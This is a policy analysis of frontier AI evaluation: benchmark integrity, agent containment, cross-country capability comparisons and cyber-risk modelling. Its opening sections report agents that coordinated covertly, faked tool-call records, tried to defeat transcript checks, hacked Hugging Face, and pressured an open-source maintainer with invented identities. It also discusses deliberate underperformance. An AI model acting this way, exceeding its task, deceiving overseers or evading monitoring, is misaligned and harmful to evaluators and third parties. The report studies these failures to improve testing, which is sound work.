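An AI agent can also look for the answers during a test. CAISI found that agents can use their tools to cheat, and it built software to search old transcripts for examples. The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened.

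OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models. The main model was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Each agent was supposed to work alone and exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a flag. But some tasks were impossible because the benchmark's developers had included flaws that nobody could exploit in the intended way.

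Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They all installed software from the same internal repository, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July one of them set up a message board by creating folders in the repository's cache. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. They did not submit these flags because they expected the scoring system to check their transcripts for how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check. If the agents had submitted the flags, OpenAI could have recorded many false successes.

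The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Some looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and others tried to swap the target software for an easier version. A third group sought records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated data, and then ran their own code on the servers.

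About 700 agents took part in the attack. They wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, but joined in to help the group. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, so the evidence for what the agents did is strong. The scope did not include how often agents behave like this in other tests, and the investigators could not run the prototype themselves.

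This case weakens several of the usual checks, including reading transcripts to catch cheating. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes METR found were small trials. METR had to rely on AI to search the transcripts, and the search missed some of the faking. Testers therefore need a second record, such as a log of network traffic, on a machine the agents can't reach.

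Confidence intervals are also unreliable when agents share what they learn. The Wilson formula treats each attempt as independent, but when 1,200 agents share the same trick, their attempts are closer to one independent attempt than to 1,200.

METR also judged that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have. Most hacking tests measure one agent at a time, so they may understate what an attacker could do by running many together.

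The simplest lesson is to check the tasks. Testers can run a known solution to each one before the test starts. For tasks without a known solution, the difficulty estimates from NIST's statistical method can help them find suspicious ones, such as a task that every strong model fails.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

The ExploitGym agents knew which benchmark they were working on and used its published paper to guess how it was scored. Much of what they did depended on that guess. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual, or do worse on purpose, and its score would then be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

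A low score looks the same whether a model can't do a task or didn't try. The most direct check is to give the model matched tasks under two descriptions, for example as ordinary software work and as preparation for a cyberattack, and compare the scores.

Suppose a model completes 16% of the items when testers describe them as ordinary work, and 10% when they describe them as preparation for an attack. Testers who used only the attack description would underestimate the model's ability by more than a third. This especially affects reassuring results, because a finding that a model can't help an attacker is weak evidence if the model performed below its ability.

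The comparison would need about 490 separate tasks under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10%. With 41 tasks, the number in ExploitBench, the chance would be about one in eight. The comparison would also miss a model that held back equally under both descriptions.

Testers can also read the model's reasoning. The ExploitGym agents tried to alter the record of their actions but made little effort to alter their reasoning, so for now the reasoning may be the more reliable record. Reading it is not enough, though, because a model may not write down its reasons for holding back.

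A third option is to train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, the model could probably do the work already. But the training might also teach the model something new, and testers would need the developer's help to train a closed model. CAISI sometimes gets versions with reduced safeguards, which might be less likely to underperform deliberately on dangerous tasks, though this would need testing too.

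### Containment at a government test site

Government laboratories face the same problem. The UK AISI incident of July 2026 arose from one hacking challenge, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said several cases came close to causing it.

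The causes resembled those of the Hugging Face break-in. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved when they had the correct instructions. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI could not say for certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

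The institute had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Removing it makes a test safer but may lower the score. Testers could put copies of the websites and tools that agents need inside a sealed network, and allow live internet access only in a few closely watched runs. They should publish which arrangement produced each score.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The agencies recommend limiting agents to an approved list of network addresses, using each computer only once, blocking unplanned communication between agents, and preparing a way to shut agents down quickly. They also advise testers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

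An approved list alone would not have stopped the message board at OpenAI, because agents needed the software repository for their work. Giving each agent its own temporary copy of the repository would have closed that channel. But this would cost more, and a centre with $20 million a year would have to pay for it from the same budget as its tests.

Containment failures also interrupt measurement. UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. If the US centre had to stop for two months, developers might release several important models before it could test them. A break-out would also be more damaging for the US centre than for UK AISI, because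 the centre would hold models with reduced safeguards and run some tests on classified systems.

### Current guidance

NIST's main guidance on running benchmarks is AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models and agents. The agency took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a goal and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. AI 800-3 provides statistical methods for analysing and reporting.

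Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their reliability in use, based on tests of 14 models. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try again, but not for a power company that needs it to work every time. An average success rate isn't enough to assess both uses, so the centre would also need to report how consistent a system is.

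The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government testing bodies, published best practices in July. The practices cover how to design a test, run elicitation experiments, write and debug the code, and track results. They apply only to tests graded by software, often using another language model, so they leave out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants.

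NIST has started to fill part of that gap. On 24 November it published a draft of SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Evaluators don't have to follow any of this guidance, and H.R. 9363 would keep NIST's testing standards voluntary.

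## Comparing systems over time and between countries

H.R. 9363 would have the centre track over time what AI systems can do and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. A single benchmark is not much use for either task, because benchmarks soon become too easy and testers seldom run new ones on every old model. CAISI therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, then converts the difference between two scores into months.

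CAISI (2026) used this method in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested at that point, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked only about two months behind. Officials would plan differently for a two-month gap than for an eight-month one, so it matters how CAISI arrived at its estimate.

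### From many benchmarks to one score

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. If one student gets 70% on an easy paper and another gets 60% on a hard one, the percentages alone don't show who is better. But if enough other students have answered questions from both papers, an examiner can estimate how hard each question is and place all the students on the same scale. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

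It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. σ converts any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in θ. The formula therefore assumes that this ratio is the same for every task.

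CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them from a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. In the best fit, the weighted number of tasks each model is predicted to solve matches the weighted number it did solve. If two models attempt the same tasks and get the same weighted total, they get the same θ, even if one solved harder tasks.

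In May the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. This stops a benchmark from dominating just because it has a lot of tasks, but it also makes some tasks count for more than others. If CAISI had used only the nine benchmarks in its main results table, one question from a 30-question maths test would have counted about three times as much as one of the 285 capture-the-flag challenges. An official who cares mainly about hacking might want different weights.

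The fit fixes only the differences between models. Adding the same amount to every θ and every δ would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. CAISI reports the results on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. (Its May evaluation describes 200 points as three times the odds, which is the same scale, since the square root of ten is about 3.2.)

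GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, a difference few people would notice.

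| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (imputed) |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
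| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The raw percentages give a much smaller odds ratio than 14. On the capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% (odds of 2.4) and V4 scored 32% (odds of 0.47), a ratio of about 5. The ratio is about 4.5 on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and less than 2 on SWE-bench Verified.

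Averaging over tasks of different difficulty explains at least part of this. Suppose V4 solves half of the hacking challenges 58% of the time and the other half 6% of the time, for an average of 32%. If GPT-5.5's odds of success were 14 times V4's on every challenge, it would solve the first half 95% of the time and the second half 47% of the time, for an average of 71%. These averages match CAISI's table, but the odds ratio between them is only about 5. Very easy and very hard tasks also bring the averages closer together, because both models score close to 100% on the very easy ones and close to zero on the very hard ones.

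This shows that the raw scores are compatible with a 460-point gap, but it doesn't prove that the gap in hacking is that large, because the 460 points are an average over five domains. V4's 32% is also imputed. CAISI had results for only some of the challenges and used the item response model to estimate the score on the full set, so the 32% can't be an independent check on that model.

### From a score to a lag in months

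Analysts convert a score into a lag by finding the date when the leading country first had a model that performed as well. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It also drew a trend line through the scores of each country's record-setting models and found that the two lines were roughly eight months apart in time.

The length of the lag depends on how fast the leader is improving. If GPT-5 stood at about 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 the following April, the American frontier was gaining about 55 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month of progress, so statistical error in the score is far too small to explain the difference between a lag of eight months and one of two.

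The choice of benchmarks explains most of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's combined scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high. But V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks (FrontierScience and all three maths tests). A developer could accurately report only those four results and give the impression that its model had caught up.

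V4 fell well behind on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the capture-the-flag challenges. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles mostly private, although a few outside organisations may have seen them. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published the tasks. For each task, the model receives a working command-line tool (a program run by typing instructions) and must rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases the new version passes.

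V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 16 points behind on the private PortBench. As with GLM-5.2, contamination could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but so could the different kind of programming, since SWE-bench Verified tests how well a model fixes reported bugs. CAISI could test for contamination by writing new bug-fixing tasks like those in the public benchmark and keeping them secret.

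Two models with about the same combined score can still differ on individual benchmarks. V4 and GPT-5 are about equal overall, but V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, clearly higher than the 63% CAISI gave GPT-5 in December 2025, if the two set-ups were comparable.

A lag in time is also a poor measure of the leader's current lead in capability. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a score of 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 261 points more about two months later. After a jump like that, a follower that has just matched a February model may be only a few months behind but still far behind in capability.

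### The open-weight gap in hacking

In a July 2026 study, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months. The institute cares about the gap because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally good model without safeguards.

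UK AISI looked for closed models with similar results and compared release dates, rather than combining its tests into one score. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking, so V4's lag there was more than seven months, outside the range in the study's headline.

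CAISI's estimate of eight months and UK AISI's estimate of four to seven can both be right. CAISI's covers five domains, while UK AISI's covers only hacking. The low end of UK AISI's range comes from GLM-5.2, which is newer than V4. For V4 alone, UK AISI's results run from five months to more than seven, fairly close to CAISI's figure. CAISI also compares countries, whereas UK AISI compares open models with closed ones, but in practice both mostly compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones.

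CAISI's July report is consistent with UK AISI's. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6 from February. That makes the lag about six months overall and four in hacking. Some of China's apparent two-month gain on the United States between V4 and GLM-5.2 may come from a change in scoring, because by July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, from the combined score.

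The evidence that the hacking gap shrank is moderate, because UK AISI's earlier and later ranges overlap and the later one is based on two models. The institute also did little to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. For general ability, the gap may even have grown a little. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own combined index, put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for the period since January was four months.

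### Newer estimates

Several groups have published estimates since August, and at first they seem to disagree.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months, as of October |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
| UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | About 4 months at release, 5 when the weights came out |

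Epoch AI's hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 171 each. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months does not show that the gap has widened since UK AISI's estimate of four to seven, because the two groups used different end dates. UK AISI measured from one model's release to the other's. Epoch AI measured back from October, although GLM-5.3 was already in use by August. Measured at its release, GLM-5.3 would have been only about four or five months behind.

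A follower's lag grows by a day every day and falls suddenly when the follower releases a better model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days had passed since a closed model first reached its score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A centre that published the lag once a year could therefore report a widening or narrowing gap just because of where the year ended in the release cycle.

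Raschka's figures also separate openness from nationality, which most of the other comparisons mix up. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. China's best open-weight model was therefore about three months ahead of the best American one, even though American closed models led overall. Which country is ahead depends on whether the comparison covers all models or only those that anyone can download.

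*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) provides the most useful new evidence on hacking. In July, UK AISI had warned that its results could not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched it, doing about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. UK AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held". The danger grows even if the gap stays steady, because the hacking ability that anyone can download keeps rising.

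Other measures of ability can produce a lag in the same way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In that data, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's four months. Reporting the ratio alongside the lag would help readers, since the same lag means a larger difference in ability when progress is fast.

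### Objections to CAISI's method

One objection is that outsiders can't check secret tests, and PortBench is the clearest case. As of May, CAISI had promised a fuller description of it but not published one. The standard error of V4's score, 5.4 points, suggests that PortBench has fewer than 100 tasks. The objection is weaker for the other two benchmarks on which V4 did badly, because the capture-the-flag set is public and ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent foundation.

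A related worry is that CAISI could have picked tests that American models do well on. CAISI replied that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, although a published fingerprint of the list would let others confirm it. It doesn't show that the set was sensible, because tests chosen in good faith can still be lopsided and produce a wrong estimate of the lag.

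*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of every period is a mistake, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was written. Item response theory deals with part of this problem. CAISI's July fit included six older benchmarks that linked earlier models to later ones, so CAISI did not need to run every test on every model. The method also accounts for how little an easy test reveals. The information a task gives about a model's capability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model solves it, so a task the model solves half the time is nearly nine times as informative as one it solves 97% of the time. The three maths tests can therefore do little to separate the leading models.

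Missing results can still distort comparisons. As the Stanford AIMS Lab notes in its textbook on AI measurement, the gaps in such tables are not random, because newer models tend to be more capable and are evaluated on different tests. Linking the old tests to the new ones then depends on the models evaluated on both. If developers have since trained on the older benchmarks, those tests will look easier than they were, and the error will affect the whole scale.

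Thirty-five AI models is also a small sample for item response theory. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 sets of conditions and compared four ways of fitting the statistical models. The methods fast enough for large benchmarks could rank systems unreliably when there were few systems or when their abilities were close together. The slower traditional methods sometimes could not finish. CAISI's one-parameter model has fewer quantities to estimate than more complex versions, which should help, but a similar simulation with 35 AI models and CAISI's own benchmarks would be worth publishing.

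The trend lines rest on even fewer data points. CAISI draws them only through models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that worked through problems step by step before answering. It assumes that each line is straight. It helpfully shades the range of plausible lines around each one at the 95% level. At 55 points a month, an error of 100 points in the American line would change the lag by nearly two months in either direction, an uncertainty that the figure "about eight months" doesn't show on its own.

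The most fundamental objection is that one number can't describe many skills. The formula requires the better model to be better at everything, which was plainly not true of V4 and Opus 4.6. CAISI said it chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well. Those are good reasons to use it as a summary, but the centre would be measuring particular threats, and a model could be average overall and unusually good at virology. Researchers at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, have built a version called BenchMIRT that estimates several capabilities at once. In July, CAISI took the simpler step of estimating hacking ability separately, and found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

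Even within hacking, ranking models on a single scale can mislead. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the hacking scale using only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while other models had results from several benchmarks. They labelled the comparison preliminary and gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at writing exploits than at other kinds of hacking. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each led on one of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks, so either could have come out ahead if CAISI had used only one.

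H.R. 9363 asks for comparisons at "capability milestones", which would avoid the need for the single score. The centre could name an achievement and record when a model from each country first managed it. This needs no statistical model, and officials would understand it easily. However, the result would depend heavily on the milestone chosen. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in the spring of 2026, and Kimi K3 did so about three months later, in July. If the milestone had been taking full control of a target in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 would not have reached it. The centre would do best to choose several milestones in advance, including some that no model has reached, such as completing UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro managed.

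## Estimating risk from test results

A comparison can establish that one model is better at hacking than another, but officials can't estimate the expected damage from that alone. The damage depends on how many people would attack, how often they would try, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. Tests of a model mainly help estimate the success rate.

### A worked example

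All the figures in this example are invented. Without AI, 40 criminal groups each make five attempts a year to break into company networks. Of these 200 attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50 million, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. With AI, the work is easier and more groups join in. Now 60 groups each make eight attempts a year, 3% of the attempts succeed, and the expected harm is $720 million a year.

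| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 | 60 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 | × 1.6 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| Expected harm per year | $200 million | $720 million | × 3.6 |

The three increases are about the same size, so each accounts for roughly a third of the growth in harm. If analysts had accounted only for the model raising the success rate to 3%, they would have estimated $300 million in harm.

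Because the inputs are multiplied together, a 10% error in any of them changes the answer by 10%. The input analysts know least about therefore matters most. If they are unsure of all four, they can vary one at a time while keeping the others at their "with AI" values.

| Input | Plausible range | Expected harm per year | What could narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1% to 9% | $240 million to $2.16 billion | Laboratory tests, in part |
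| Harm per success | $20 million to $125 million | $288 million to $1.8 billion | Insurance claims and past cases |
| Groups | 30 to 120 | $360 million to $1.44 billion | Intelligence and police work |
| Attempts per group | 4 to 16 | $360 million to $1.44 billion | Intelligence and incident records |

The success rate is the largest source of uncertainty in this estimate, and laboratory tests could narrow it. Testers could run the model against copies of company networks monitored by defenders. If that narrowed the success rate to between 2% and 4.5%, the estimate would range from $480 million to $1.08 billion. The harm per success would then be the largest source of uncertainty, and testing the model would not reduce that uncertainty.

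In practice, all four inputs are uncertain at once. Analysts usually handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process thousands of times. Suppose each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. Then 90% of the results fall between about $130 million and $4.1 billion. After the laboratory work, they fall between about $180 million and $2.9 billion. The laboratory work cuts the ratio of top to bottom to a quarter for the input it measures, but only to about half for the combined result.

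The simulated results average about $1.3 billion, well above the $720 million from multiplying the best guesses, because a few very bad combinations raise the average. An office that reported only the product of its best guesses would understate the expected harm.

### Breaking an attack into steps

A single success rate is hard to estimate because an attack has many steps, and AI may help with only some of them. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, since a serious accident usually takes several failures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the engineers' methods to AI.

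An event tree starts with a triggering event, such as a criminal finding an unpatched server, and branches at each step into success and failure. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In both, analysts estimate each step separately and combine the results. If an attack needs every step to work, its chance of success is the steps' chances multiplied together. With eleven steps, each with an 81% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 10% of the time. If AI raised each step to 90%, the attack would succeed about 31% of the time, roughly three times as often, though a benchmark for any one step would show only a modest gain.

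When an attacker has two ways in and needs only one, the probability that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), provided the two are independent. If one works 30% of the time and the other 20%, at least one works 44% of the time.

Steps are often not independent, though. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at both of two steps, and the other half fail at both. Each step has a 50% success rate, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but half the attackers get through. A Bayesian network accounts for this dependence by adding a node for skill and making the chance of success at each step depend on it. In a network for AI risk, the ability of the AI system can be such a node, and test results can enter the calculation as a benchmark score that stands in for that ability.

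Murray and colleagues want this kind of modelling to link benchmark scores to harm. An analyst might then conclude, with 90% confidence, that any model above a certain score would cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year. Regulators in other industries already set limits in this form. The US aviation authority limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. But aviation has a long record of flights and failures, while there is very little data on harm from AI.

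### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The most detailed public attempt to get from AI test scores to expected harm is by the same organisation, SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, worked in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading cyber power.
2. They described each scenario by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics.
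3. They estimated these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. They chose two benchmarks as indicators of AI ability: Cybench, with 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws.
5. They asked for estimates of how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network by Monte Carlo simulation, and expressed the risk in dollars of damage a year.

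One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. Gangs of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger criminal group, break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt the firms' data.

| Without AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The most likely values give 2,000 attempts a year and, at a success rate of about 10%, 200 successful attacks. But even before accounting for AI, the estimated number of attempts ranges from 75 if both inputs are at the low end to 20,000 if both are at the high end.

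The figure of ten gangs shows how much guesswork goes into a baseline. Murray and colleagues assumed that 700 criminals and gangs rent ransomware, and that about 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, leaving 80; that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, leaving 32; and that 29% of the 32 get in through a software flaw, leaving about ten. Other sources they cite found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using those figures instead of the 40% for theft and encryption would have roughly doubled the number of gangs.

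One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. Divided by the researchers' count of criminals, that is about 160,000 attempts per person, so the source was probably counting every phishing email or scan. The researchers instead estimated that a gang has time for about 150 real attempts a year. They also worked backwards from police and industry records, which suggested about 35 successes per gang. Dividing that by the 10% success rate gave 350 attempts. They settled on 200.

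In the second method, the success rate does not affect the estimated number of successes. If the true rate were 5%, the same records would imply 700 attempts and still 35 successes. When good records of successful attacks exist, analysts can estimate successes directly, without relying on uncertain figures for attempts and success rates.

### Asking experts

No records link a Cybench score to the number of successful ransomware attacks, so SaferAI had to rely on expert judgement. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is designed to stop confident or senior people from swaying the group before everyone has given a view.

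Each expert first worked alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their estimates alone. The ransomware scenario had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide up to 50 sets of estimates. The process can take weeks or months.

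Experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI's assumed ability rose. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Averaging over nine people reduces the effect of such mistakes but doesn't eliminate it.

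Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. This tests only whether the experts are consistent with each other, so all nine could still be wrong.

SaferAI lacked the resources to consult human experts on all nine scenarios. For the other eight, it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five kinds of security expert. On the ransomware scenario, where it used both methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and because the inputs are multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

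In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than in the baseline without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The language model's written rationale for the lower estimates was that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off the long tail of high values lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same, so at least part of the apparent fall in risk is a side effect of the method.

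Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, and they do not model how defenders would respond. Their more useful result is that no single input drove the increase across the scenarios, so the centre could not safely treat one input, such as the success rate, as a stand-in for risk.

Publishing the numbers also lets critics say where they disagree. Someone who thinks there are 30 gangs instead of 10 can change that input and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible with a statement that AI "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware.

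### Attackers who adapt

The US government has tried to calculate security risks in this way before. After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to decide what to protect. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The worked example above uses the same formula but divides threat into groups and attempts.

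Congress asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on scientific questions, to assess the department's methods. The council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three parts as a way to organise information, but found that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Apart from the natural disaster models, it found none of the department's methods good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they worked.

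The models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes use the same formula, and the National Research Council rated them near the state of the art. Even mature risk assessments like these are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten. These models stand out because engineers have decades of river records and can compare predictions with what happened. A wide range is therefore no reason to reject an estimate of AI risk, but having no way to check the estimate is a more serious problem.

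The department's model of bioterrorism was so complex that it needed more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support, and outsiders could not understand or test it. A model of AI-assisted biological attacks could easily have the same problems, because there are so few past attacks to learn from.

Intelligent attackers raise a further difficulty. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox pointed out in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose an attack on a network has a 10% chance of success on half of all days and no chance on the others. An attacker who can tell the difference attacks on every vulnerable day and no others. The average threat is 50% and the average vulnerability is 5%, which multiply to 2.5%. But the chance of a successful attack actually averages 5%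 per day, because threat and vulnerability rise together.

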